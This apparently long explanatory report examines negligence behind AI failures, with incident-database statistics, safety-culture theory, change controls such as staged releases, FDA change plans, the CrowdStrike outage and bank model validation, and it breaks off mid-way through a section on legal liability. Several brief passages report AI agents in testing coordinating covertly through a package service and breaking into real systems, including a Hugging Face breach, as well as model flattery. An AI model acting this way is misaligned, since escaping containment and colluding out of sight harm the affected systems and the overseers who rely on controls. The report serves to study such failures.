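In Toyota's factories, any worker who sees a fault can pull a cord to call for help, and the assembly line stops if the team cannot fix the problem in time. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts described a similar practice on American aircraft carriers. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck may suspend flight operations without asking a superior, and the navy does not punish a sailor who turns out to be wrong.

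The best-known evidence from industry comes from a car factory in Fremont, California. General Motors closed it in 1982 after years of poor quality and labour disputes. Two years later it reopened as a joint venture under Toyota's management, with many of the same workers, and soon built some of the best cars in the General Motors group. But Toyota also changed almost everything else, including the training and the treatment of staff, so nobody can say how much the cord that workers pulled to stop the line contributed.

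A right to stop work does little good if people are afraid to use it. In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that one of them, Tomek Korbak, was METR's technical contact at the company. Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. OpenAI says the three broke its rules on handling information. It did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. In a joint letter, the three wrote that colleagues were now "afraid to speak".

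OpenAI has not publicly given its specific reasons for dismissing the three employees, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. A company may have good reasons for dismissing people who happen to work on safety. But the effect on others depends on why they believe the three were dismissed. An engineer who must decide at 3 a.m. whether to halt an expensive run may remember the dismissals.

A company can check whether people use their right to stop work by counting how often they do, but a low count doesn't always mean the work is safe. Amy Edmondson's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996) compared hospital units and found that the better-led ones had more recorded medication errors, apparently because their nurses were more willing to report them. Similarly, a testing team that has not stopped a run in a year may be afraid to stop one.

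### Normal accidents or high reliability?

Two schools of thought disagree about how much such remedies can achieve. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways operators cannot foresee or quickly understand. Tight coupling means that one failure leads to the next too fast for people to intervene. Perrow's main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where a valve stuck open while a light on the control panel suggested it had closed.

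Rochlin, La Porte, Roberts and others replied that some organisations run dangerous technology for years with very few accidents. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant. These high-reliability organisations train constantly, treat small errors as signs of larger ones, and let the person who knows most make the decision in an emergency, regardless of rank.

Both sides have evidence:

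- **For normal accidents.** The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of US nuclear weapons. He found many close calls in an organisation that had every reason to be careful. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing a fence and raised the alarm. The figure was probably a bear. Because of faulty wiring, the alarm at an airfield in Wisconsin was the signal to launch nuclear-armed fighters, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.
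- **For high reliability.** Carriers launch and land aircraft every minute or so on a short, crowded deck, with young crews who change constantly, and serious accidents are rare. Even Three Mile Island looks less inevitable on closer inspection. Andrew Hopkins points out that a valve had stuck open in much the same way at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors wrote memos warning that operators could misread the situation, but the warning did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island.

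Neither theory is easy to test. Perrow's supporters can say that a complex system with no accidents has not run for long enough, while supporters of high-reliability theory can say that an organisation that has an accident had already stopped being highly reliable.

OpenAI's test system was complex in Perrow's sense. Agents in separate tests used a service for installing software as a message board, and nobody had planned for them to cooperate. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models broke into real systems during testing, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. This suggests that one company's carelessness is not the whole explanation, although all three face the same competitive pressure. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent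 a repeat.

But people had about six weeks between the first sighting and the breach, and several chances to intervene, so the system was not tightly coupled in the way that matters most. The incident was therefore closer to Davis-Besse, where an organisation received a warning and did not pass it on, than to an accident that unfolded too fast for anyone to understand.

Perrow's theory is more useful as a caution about OpenAI's repairs. The company plans several overlapping, independent layers of control, so an agent should have to defeat all of them. But Sagan found that extra safeguards, such as the alarm wiring in Wisconsin, can interact in unexpected ways. He also found that they can make people less careful, because they assume another layer will catch the problem.

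Perrow recommended simplifying systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, slowing them down or, in the worst cases, giving them up. OpenAI has moved some way in this direction. It paused reinforcement learning (training that uses a reward signal) on new models for two weeks, according to The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety*, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. The high-reliability approach is harder to copy, because carrier crews practise with aircraft whose behaviour is well understood, while an AI company tests each new model partly to find out what it will do.

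## How many AI failures are caused by negligence?

Nobody knows what share of AI failures negligence causes. The failures at Knight Capital, Uber and OpenAI are well documented because a regulator, an investigator or the company itself published a detailed account. So these cases can't show how common similar lapses are elsewhere. To estimate that, researchers have to use public databases of AI incidents, which record what happened much better than why it happened.

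### What the databases count

The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project, has collected reports of harm and near misses since November 2020. In 2021 Williams and Yampolskiy reviewed the 92 incidents then in the database and found some degree of malicious intent in eight, or 9%. In three of these, people manipulated AI systems into showing inappropriate content or producing hate speech. Two others involved hacking, and one involved faked video and audio of a public official. In the remaining two, the AI could be seen as the aggressor. In one, a video-game opponent exploited a bug to overpower human players, and in the other, bots built to edit Wikipedia made competing edits.

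Williams and Yampolskiy inferred that most AI incidents are accidents, if the 92 in the sample are representative. But "accident" here means only that nobody intended harm, so it includes negligent failures, which somebody could have foreseen.

*How Does AI Fail Us?* (Zhan, Sun and Miranda, 2023) analysed 466 incidents from 2013 to 2023 using computer-assisted grounded theory, which builds categories from the cases instead of starting with a fixed list. It identified six modes of failure: malfunction, misuse, algorithmic bias, lapses of oversight, failure to respond to the situation, and conflict with human values. Even the exact share of incidents in each mode would not show how many were caused by negligence, because the modes describe how a system failed. A malfunction, for example, may come from a fault that no reasonable test would have found or from code that nobody tested.

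The AI Incident Database now also labels incidents under a scheme from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In 2026 it listed these totals for 988 incidents:

| Question | Most common label | Second label | Other or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was the main cause? | AI: 699 (71%) | Human: 281 (28%) | 8 (1%) |
| Was the outcome intended? | Unintentional: 560 (57%) | Intentional: 416 (42%) | 12 (1%) |
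| When did it happen? | After deployment: 958 (97%) | Before deployment: 22 (2%) | 8 (1%) |

People may have caused more than the 28% of incidents labelled "human" in the first row, because the MIT scheme uses the label "AI" whenever the harm arose from a decision or action of the system itself. Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 would fit the "AI" label, although by xAI's account the company had left retired instructions where another update could reactivate them. The "human" label covers deliberate fraud as well as careless choices of training data.

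Intentional harm makes up a much larger share here than the 9% figure from 2021. The definitions differ, but the mix of incidents has also changed, and 193 of the 988 incidents now involve fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. The number of negligent failures can therefore grow even as their share of the database shrinks.

Two smaller studies examine causes more directly. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) randomly sampled 200 incidents from the same database and linked 89 (45%) to AI failure, meaning errors, malfunctions, declining performance or biased output. In one case from the database, an Arkansas programme used an algorithm to allocate hours of home care to people with disabilities. The software mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, causing wrong calculations for more than 19% of the people in the programme. People complained, but neither the state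 agency nor the vendor found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software.

This looks negligent, but Hoffmann does not count negligence separately. She says that judging borderline cases with certainty would require knowing how developers and deployers made their decisions, which outsiders generally don't know. She assumes that the harm was unintentional unless evidence shows otherwise.

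*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (Hadan, Hadi Mogavi and colleagues, 2025) examined 202 privacy and ethical incidents and found widespread harm from poor organisational decisions and failures to comply with the law. This is the closest to direct evidence that negligence is common. However, a poor decision can be deliberate rather than negligent, and the sample was limited to privacy and ethics, so the finding may not apply to crashes or outages.

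### Failures that never reach the press

The databases rely mostly on journalism, and journalists choose stories that will interest readers. Suppose that in one year there are 1,000 unintended AI failures and 100 deepfake scams, and that newspapers report 5% of the failures and 80% of the scams. A database built from those reports would contain 50 failures and 80 scams, so failures would make up 38% of the database but 91% of the actual incidents. Nobody can correct for this bias because the real reporting rates are unknown.

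Many of the errors most relevant to negligence are also hard for journalists to discover. For example, the public learned only from the companies' own disclosures that graders at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were reading models' reasoning during training. This is probably one reason why just 22 of the 988 classified incidents happened before deployment.

Press reports also cover the public aftermath more than the cause. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, collected 9,705 entries, each represented by one news article, from three incident databases. They used a language model to extract how companies, courts, regulators and others had responded, and could classify the responses in 6,893 entries. The most common response was an investigation, found in 2,250 entries, about a third. Explicit denial or avoidance appeared in 288, or 4%.

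An article that mentions an investigation may appear long before the investigation ends, and the company may never publish the result. Popchanovska and colleagues point out that engineering fixes, retraining and changes to monitoring usually stay in internal records, while lawsuits and fines are more often public. So we can't tell from their figures how often companies found a careless mistake and quietly corrected it.

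### What companies tell investors

Companies listed on US exchanges have to file regular reports with the SEC, the regulator that investigated Knight Capital, and can face legal liability for misleading statements in them. These reports might therefore reveal causes that the press missed. To test this, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, matched 307 incidents from the AI Incident Database to 21 listed US companies and searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports for the 12 months after each incident.

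| Strongest disclosure found | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a legal consequence, such as a lawsuit or investigation | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only a general warning about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The few substantive disclosures mostly concerned incidents with large financial effects or formal legal consequences. For example, the property company Zillow reported an impact of about $304 million, and the impact at General Motors' self-driving subsidiary Cruise was about $478 million. To check whether their search had missed anything, Chincholikar and Chawla read all the relevant filings for 40 of the incidents with no substantive disclosure, and found no substantive disclosures in them.

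Omitting an incident from a filing is not evidence of wrongdoing. Companies must disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and one bad chatbot answer rarely matters to the finances of Alphabet, which accounted for 86 of the 307 incidents. A company may also have explained a failure on its website, which the study did not cover. The sample included no privately held companies.

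*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), a larger study with a different method, reached a similar result. It matched 1,901 incidents from three databases to company filings and found that the companies had reported only 33 of them (1.7%). General warnings have become much more common. Companies had never disclosed the relevant type of risk for 61% of system failures in 2016–2019, compared with 19% in 2024–2026. But readers can't tell from a general warning that AI "may" make errors whether anyone skipped a test.

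### Judging foresight after the event

Even with full records, someone would have to judge whether each failure was foreseeable, already knowing that it happened. In a 1975 paper, later reprinted, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed how much knowing an outcome can affect people's judgment (*Hindsight ≠ foresight*, Fischhoff, 2003).

In Fischhoff's first experiment, people read a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. They estimated the probability of four possible outcomes, using only the information in the account. Fischhoff did not tell one group how the war ended, and he told each of four other groups that a different one of the outcomes had occurred. For each outcome, the table compares the average estimate of the group told no outcome with that of the group told that this outcome had occurred.

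| Outcome | Estimate without knowing the outcome | Estimate after being told it happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

At most one of these outcomes actually happened, yet each seemed more predictable to the people who believed it had. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and their estimates were still too high.

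Later studies have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of repeated studies, lists one successful replication, with 890 participants, and two that failed. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* reports a newer experiment in which people judging in hindsight rated the actual outcome as 59% likely. When the same people were then told to judge as if in foresight, their average estimate fell to 49%, close to the estimate of people who began in foresight. Clear instructions may therefore reduce the bias more than Fischhoff's second experiment suggests.

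Hindsight probably makes some AI accidents look negligent. Missing information can have the opposite effect, because a reviewer classifying an incident may call it an accident if they have seen no evidence that a warning was ignored. These two errors do not necessarily cancel out. Reviewers could reduce the effect of hindsight by judging only documents written before the incident, mixed with similar documents from projects that did not fail, but companies seldom release the internal records this would require.

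Coders also disagree about easier questions, which don't require them to judge what anyone should have foreseen. Two people labelled the responses in 300 of Popchanovska and colleagues' entries and chose identical sets of labels for only 81.

### What lies behind "human error"

Aviation has better data because investigators can obtain internal evidence from the organisations involved. The NTSB, which investigated the Tempe crash, can require companies to provide documents and witnesses to testify, and it publishes a probable cause. In England, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body has had similar legal powers over hospitals since 2023. The AI Incident Database, by contrast, relies on published reports.

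Investigators in these fields have also learned not to stop at "human error", because blaming the operator can leave a design fault in place. During the Second World War, American bomber pilots who had just landed sometimes retracted the wheels when they meant to raise the wing flaps. The psychologist Alphonse Chapanis noticed that the B-17's switches for the wheels and flaps were alike and close together. He proposed giving the controls different shapes and putting a small wheel on the one for the landing gear.

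The safety researcher Sidney Dekker argues in *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error* (2006) that an error of this kind is the start of an investigation, because investigators still have to explain why the action made sense to the person at the time. The US Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* (1999) had made a similar case for hospitals, attributing most medical errors to faulty systems and conditions rather than reckless individuals.

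The same applies to people who supervise AI. According to Hoffmann, US road-safety regulators partly blamed poor design for drivers' failure to watch the road while using driver assistance. In many of the crashes they examined, the system had handed control back to the driver less than a second before impact. Amazon's explanation of the Kiro outage stops at "user error", whereas a similar inquiry would examine what led to the error.

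Williams and Yampolskiy describe "practical drift", in which staff slowly depart from written procedures because their own methods are more efficient. The shortcuts work until an unusual event requires everyone to coordinate closely again. An investigator who looks only at the day of the failure will find one careless employee, and may miss that managers had tolerated the practice for years.

This approach often moves responsibility to someone else, which partly answers some people's worry that it excuses everyone because any mistake has an explanation. The Therac-25's operator was not negligent, but its manufacturer was, and managers who tolerate unsafe shortcuts may be negligent too.

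Negligence is harder to count when one incident involves several careless parties. For example, the founder of PocketOS kept no recent backup outside Railway, and Railway let programs delete data immediately, although it delayed deletions made through its website. A study that counts every incident to which negligence contributed will get a much higher figure than one that counts only those where it was the main cause. Aviation has this problem too, even with its investigators. Safety researchers often say that human error contributes to 70–80% of accidents, but that figure combines recklessness with slips that any competent pilot might make.

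### The strongest claim the data allow

Roughly half of publicly recorded AI incidents involve harm that nobody intended. The figure is 57% under the MIT labels, and Hoffmann linked 45% of her sample to AI failure, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Both figures combine negligent failures with accidents, and no study has reliably separated the two, so neither figure measures negligence. The share involving negligence could even exceed 57%, because an incident labelled intentional, such as a scam, may also involve a company that neglected its safeguards.

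It is also fair to call negligence a recurring cause of AI failures. Investigators, regulators and the companies themselves have documented neglected precautions at several of the largest AI developers, and Hadan and colleagues found poor organisational decisions behind many incidents at other organisations. But the evidence does not show that negligence causes most AI failures, or that it causes only a few.

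## Which controls on changes have been proposed, and do they work?

Most controls proposed for AI updates come from ordinary software engineering. Each catches only some faults, as an invented example illustrates.

An online shop's language-model assistant handles 100,000 conversations a day. Customers complain that it takes too long to settle returns. An engineer proposes an update with new weights, trained on the best-rated conversations of the past three months, and a new sentence in the system prompt: "Settle the customer's problem in as few messages as possible." Nobody has noticed that the updated assistant promises refunds on personalised goods, such as engraved watches, which the shop does not take back. Customers ask about these goods in 1 conversation in 200.

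### One update, from proposal to full release

The shop begins by recording the exact version of everything that affects the assistant's answers, including the weights, the prompt, the training data and settings such as how long the model reasons. A record of the weights alone would have missed the changes that made Claude Code worse in spring 2026. With a full record, the shop can find mix-ups, such as a server that still runs last month's prompt, and roll back to an earlier version. It can't use the record to detect a fault in a version it meant to release. If the shop rents its model from another company, its record may also miss changes that company makes to its serving software.

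A second person then has to approve the update, and the shop's release software will not install it without that person's electronic signature. This check catches changes that one person makes alone, as at xAI in February 2025, and mistakes that a reader can see, such as a wrong returns period. It misses the refund fault, because the new sentence looks sensible and nobody can see the problem by reading the weights. The check also fails when approvers sign without reading.

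Next, the shop runs regression tests on the new version, using 2,000 saved conversations to check its behaviour as well as its facts. The tests might check whether the assistant follows the refund policy, admits when it does not know something, and avoids flattering customers. Tests like these catch known kinds of fault but miss any that nobody thought to measure, as happened with GPT-4o's flattery.

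How the shop reports the results also matters. If it chose the 2,000 conversations at random, about 10 concern personalised goods. Even if the new version fails all 10, its overall score falls by only 0.5 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. If the shop reports personalised goods separately, it will see that the new version failed all 10 conversations.

Developers often have a second language model grade the answers, but this check can also miss faults. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) cites early evidence that such judges share errors even when they come from different model families. A judge that also rates quick, generous answers highly would miss the refund fault.

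The shop should compare the new version with the one now in use and, as with agents that modify themselves, with a fixed baseline such as the version it approved at launch. The baseline comparison reveals a slow decline but misses any fault the launch version already had.

The shop then releases the update in stages, to 1% of conversations, then 10%, then all of them, with a waiting period at each stage. Staged release catches faults that appear only in real use, provided they appear before the wait is over. Suppose customers learn that the shop has refused their refund ten days after the assistant promised it. The number of false promises before the first complaint then depends heavily on the waiting period:

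| Schedule | False promises in the first ten days |
|---|---|
| One day at 1%, one day at 10%, then everyone | 5 + 50 + 8 × 500 = 4,055 |
| Two weeks at 1% before going further | 10 × 5 = 50 |

Engineers call this wait a soak period. After the Claude Code complaints, Anthropic promised soak periods and gradual releases for any change that might make the model less capable, and a broad set of tests for every change to the system prompt. OpenAI planned to add an optional "alpha" phase before some launches, in which interested users try a version and comment on it. Volunteers can describe faults that don't show up in ratings, but they may not resemble ordinary users.

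During the release, software can watch a few measures and automatically restore the old version if one gets much worse. Automatic rollback catches crashes and surges of errors within minutes, even at night. It misses the refund fault, because conversations that end quickly with a happy customer look like success.

The software can also roll back an update when nothing is wrong. If it checks ten measures every hour, it makes 1,680 checks a week. If chance alone sets off 1 check in 1,000, the shop will have one or two needless rollbacks a week. Requiring the same alarm two hours in a row would prevent nearly all of these, but a real fault would run for an extra hour.

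Finally, one named person is responsible for watching the assistant after its release and can withdraw the update. If that person compares promised refunds with paid ones every week, they will find the refund fault. Monitoring also catches drift, which no test before release can find. It misses harm that nobody reports or measures, and it stops when the person responsible is on holiday or changes jobs, unless the shop names a deputy.

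Several controls protect better than one only if they fail in different ways. If three checks each catch 70% of faults independently, only 2.7% of faults get past all three. But if the checks rely on the same mistaken assumption, they will all miss any fault it hides.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

On 19 July 2024 an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights. A records system used by more than half of Britain's GP practices also failed, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*.

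The program that crashed, called a sensor, runs on each customer's computer and uses machine learning to detect attacks. The faulty update contained rules that describe suspicious behaviour and did not change the AI models. The company sends out such rules often so that customers can respond quickly to new threats.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch that dated from February. The definition of a new type of rule listed 21 values to compare, but the sensor supplied only 20. This did no harm at first because every rule had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st place, so the sensor never read that value. On 19 July, a new rule required the sensor to compare the 21st value. The sensor read memory beyond the end of its list and crashed Windows.

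Several checks had missed the mismatch. All 12 automated test cases had a wildcard in the 21st place. A separate program that validated each new rule was also written as if the sensor would supply 21 values. Several earlier rules had worked on customers' computers, but only because they too used wildcards. More tests of the same design would also have passed.

A staged release would have tested the new rule on real computers instead of relying on the engineers' assumption. CrowdStrike already released new versions of the sensor in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could stay one or two versions behind, but the rules skipped these stages. If the company had first sent the new rule to 1% of the affected machines, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Even a short wait before the wider release would probably have been enough to reveal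 the problem, because the machines crashed the next time Windows sent the sensor a common type of notification.

A rollback cannot work if the fault disables the system that would carry it out. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but a computer that crashes every time it starts may not be able to download a correction, and technicians had to repair many machines by hand. Ten days later, about 99% of the sensors were back online.

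CrowdStrike was negligent, since it already released its other updates in stages. It had a good reason to send these rules out quickly, because a late rule leaves customers open to attack, but it could have staged a release over a few hours. It now releases the rules in stages and gives customers more control over when they receive them.

### Approval in advance for medical devices

In the United States, the maker of a medical device generally needs new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found that the median review of a machine learning-enabled device in 2024 took 162 days. To avoid the wait, a maker may leave an ageing model unchanged.

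A predetermined change control plan lets the maker get future changes approved along with the original device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out three parts, which the FDA kept when it reissued the guidance in August 2025:

- The **description of modifications** lists the specific changes the maker intends to make, how often, and whether software will install them automatically.
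- The **modification protocol** explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, with pass marks set in advance.
- The **impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the maker will reduce the risks.

In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a program monitors intensive care patients and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. Its maker plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms. The maker can release a retrained version without asking the FDA again if it gives significantly fewer false alarms and its detection rate for real emergencies falls by no more than the plan allows. For example, if the original detects 90% of real emergencies and the plan allows a loss of 2 percentage points, the new version must detect at least 88%.

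In the FDA's second scenario, the maker discovers that the retrained program can also predict instability before it begins. The maker cannot advertise this without a new application, because the plan included no method for testing predictions.

The guidance recommends many of the controls in the shop example. Makers should test each new version against both the original and the latest one, using data kept separate from the training data, and should consider when they would roll back an update. If a change fails its tests and the plan itself is at fault, the maker should record the failure and not release the change. The guidance is not binding, but a maker that departs from an authorised plan will generally be selling an adulterated and misbranded device, which is illegal.

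A published example is a test of Fibresolve, a program that helps doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. The original version used only CT scans, while the new one also uses age, sex and lung capacity. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The original identified 34 of the 83 (41.0%) and the new version 37 (44.6%).

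The plan required evidence that the new version was no more than 10 percentage points worse than the original. The measured difference was +3.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.2 to +9.1, so the new version passed. Because the margin is so wide, it is important to compare each update with the original rather than with the previous version. Otherwise, three successive updates that each lost 10 points could lower the detection rate from 41% to 11%.

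The same test shows the limits of comparing updates with a fixed baseline. Among patients whose lung capacity was still fairly normal, both versions found only 11.8% of cases, so the update passed without improving the program's weakest area. The test also reused the original study's 300 patients, and a maker that does this for many updates will tend to keep the versions that happen to suit those patients. Some of the researchers work for Fibresolve's maker, though their finding is modest and they report that the improvement could be due to chance.

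Few makers use these plans. The counts conflict, but in all of them more than four in five devices have no plan. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports a count of 43 plans among 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%). Almarie and colleagues found 28 among 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%), and the consultancy Innolitics' *2025 Year in Review* lists 30 among 295 devices cleared in 2025 (10%). The two single-year counts add up to 58, more than the 43 reported for all three years, possibly because the researchers relied on different documents or definitions.

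There is little evidence on whether devices with plans are safer. *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI, points out that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture a gradual decline in performance, because makers do not have to report such a decline. The guidance does not say how accurate a language model must be before a maker may use it to judge whether an update passed, according to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*. That paper recommends an independent clinical evaluation of any update chosen this way.

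### The European rule

The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the law. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* describes an exception for changes that the provider defined at the first assessment and recorded in the technical documentation. The Act doesn't specify how detailed this description must be. "We will retrain the model on new data" might be enough, or the provider might have to state pass marks, as the FDA expects.

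The rule has hardly been tested. In July 2026 the EU adopted a law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that delays the high-risk requirements for medical devices until August 2028. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) report in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* that the cost of reassessment often leads makers to sell devices with a frozen model. A rule against careless changes can therefore encourage neglect, because a frozen model can become less accurate as the data it receives change.

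The European Commission has also proposed adding change plans to the EU's medical device law. Freyer and colleagues, one of whom works for the device maker Philips, welcome the idea but argue that it helps only with changes a maker can foresee. A plan can cover retraining on next year's scans, but not a system that keeps learning in ways nobody specified or an agent that consults a database whose contents change every day.

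### Independent validation in banks

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan and to estimate how much money they could lose. In 2011 US supervisors told banks, in guidance known as SR 11-7, to have people who had not built a model validate it. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the supervisors replaced the guidance on 17 April 2026.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, keeps effective challenge, the central idea of SR 11-7. The people who examine a model need enough expertise to find its faults, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get it changed. Validation generally comes before first use and continues afterwards, with comparisons between the model's output and actual outcomes.

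In other ways the new guidance is looser. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. It excludes generative AI and agents because they are new and changing quickly, so a bank's own policies have to cover a customer-service assistant like the one in the shop example. KPMG (2026) reports that the agencies planned to ask for information about such systems. The guidance also excludes ordinary rule-based software, such as the program that ruined Knight Capital.

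Independent validation can fail, as it did at JPMorgan Chase. In January 2012, nine months after the supervisors issued SR 11-7, bank reviewers who were independent of the model's author approved a new model for estimating how much a London trading portfolio might lose. The bank's own task force reported a year later that the reviewers had tested the model too little, and that the model ran on spreadsheets into which staff copied figures by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which halved the result and made the portfolio look safer. The bank lost about $6 billion on those trades. The formula hid part of the danger but did not cause the loss.

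### Checklists and management standards

The ML Test Score, published by Eric Breck and other Google engineers in 2017, is a list of 28 tests for a machine-learning system, seven each on data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. One test is whether the team tries a new model on a small share of traffic before releasing it fully, and another is whether it can roll a model back. A team gets half a point for doing a test by hand and recording the result, and a full point for running it automatically and regularly. The final score is the lowest of the four subtotals, so a team can't make up for neglecting one area by doing well in the others. The list predates today's language models and has no test for flattery or misuse of tools.

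The AI Risk Management Framework (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is broader and voluntary. It groups an organisation's work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. It can help a company notice that nobody is responsible for a system, but it doesn't set thresholds that an update must meet.

ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, is an international standard for managing AI, and outside auditors can certify a company against it. The certificate is evidence that the company has procedures for assessing risks and controlling changes. It provides little information about a particular update, because an auditor examines the management system and does not test each new version of a model.

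### Do approval boards make releases safer?

Many large companies require important changes to be approved by a board of managers or specialists outside the team that wrote them. The best-known evidence against this practice comes from *Accelerate* (2018), a book by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim based on four years of surveys with more than 23,000 responses. Teams that needed outside approval released less often and took longer to deliver changes and to restore service after a failure. Their changes failed just as often as other teams' did. Forsgren and her co-authors concluded that outside approval was worse than having no approval process at all, and recommended combining review by colleagues with automated tests.

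The 2019 *State of DevOps* report, a follow-up survey, had similar findings. Organisations that required outside approval were 2.6 times as likely to be among the worst performers, and the survey found no evidence that more formal approval reduced failures. One likely reason is that an approval board sees a summary of the change and rarely knows the code. Delays also lead teams to release many changes at once, which makes a fault harder to trace.

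More recent reports from the same research programme, now at Google, examine AI tools. The 2024 report estimated that a 25% increase in a team's use of AI was associated with a 7.2% fall in the stability of its releases, and suggested that AI leads people to release larger changes. In the 2025 report, AI use was associated with faster delivery but still with less stability. If this is right, keeping updates small matters more as AI writes more of the code.

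People in these surveys reported their own team's results, and it is unclear what caused what, since a company may set up a board because its systems are fragile or have failed before. The surveys also count a change as failed when it visibly damages a service and someone has to repair it. An AI update that makes a model flatter people or promise false refunds may not count as a failure for weeks, if ever. The finding is good evidence about crashes but weaker evidence about changes in behaviour, where someone outside the team might notice problems that the team's own measurements miss.

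A second opinion may still help when the reviewer knows the work well. Forsgren and her co-authors objected to approval by people far from the work, and the bank supervisors' idea of effective challenge also depends on reviewers who understand the model. For example, a specialist might spend a day trying to make the shop's assistant break its refund policy, which is a very different kind of review from a board approving twenty summaries in an hour.

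### Paperwork and urgent fixes

Critics argue that formal controls turn into paperwork, because staff learn which boxes to tick and managers take a completed form as proof of safety. CrowdStrike had test cases, a validation program and a stress test, and JPMorgan had a review group. In the research Eglovitch describes, only 72% of the FDA-approved change plans reported all four elements the researchers looked for, although some public summaries may have omitted details from the full plans.

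A control is less likely to become a formality if it acts on the system itself. Release software can block an unsigned update, or limit an update to 1% of users for two weeks, even if people fill in their forms carelessly. A company can also test its controls by putting a harmless fault into an update and seeing whether anyone catches it. If the shop planted a false refund rule and the update reached the second stage, the shop would learn more than it could from auditing its forms.

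Delay is a more serious objection, especially for security patches, where waiting leaves a known flaw open. Whether to wait another day for testing depends on what the day would prevent and what it would cost. Let q be the probability that the update breaks something, c the share of such breakages that a day of testing would catch, B the cost of a breakage, and D the expected loss from leaving the flaw open for a day. Waiting is worthwhile when

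c × q × B > D

Suppose a company's patch for a security flaw has a 1% chance of causing a $5 million outage, and a day of testing would catch 80% of such faults. Testing then saves $40,000 on average. If an attack would cost $20 million and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening that day, the delay costs $2,000 on average, so the company should test. If attackers are already using the flaw and the chance is 1 in 100, the delay costs $200,000 on average, and the company should release the patch immediately.

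Good schemes therefore include a faster route for emergencies. Under the bank supervisors' guidance, an urgent need may justify using a model before its validation is finished, provided the bank tells the people affected about the model's limitations and adds controls, such as limits on its use or closer monitoring. The shop could let one senior engineer release an emergency fix to everyone within an hour, with a second person checking it the next morning. Restoring an earlier version that is known to work should need less approval than a new fix, as long as that version still works with the rest of the system.

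People may start to use the emergency route for ordinary work. A company can watch for this by counting emergency updates. If half of all updates use the emergency route, either the normal process is too slow or people are avoiding it.

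## When is a company legally liable for negligence with AI?

A company that skips tests on an update is not automatically liable. In common-law countries such as the United States and England, someone who sues for negligence has to prove four elements. According to Lawfare, the standard of proof is a likelihood of more than 50%. Suppose a pharmacy updates its chatbot without testing it, and the chatbot tells a customer to take ten times the right dose of a medicine.

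- **Duty.** The pharmacy owed the customer reasonable care, as a business generally does to people it could physically injure.
- **Breach.** It took less care than a reasonable pharmacy would have taken.
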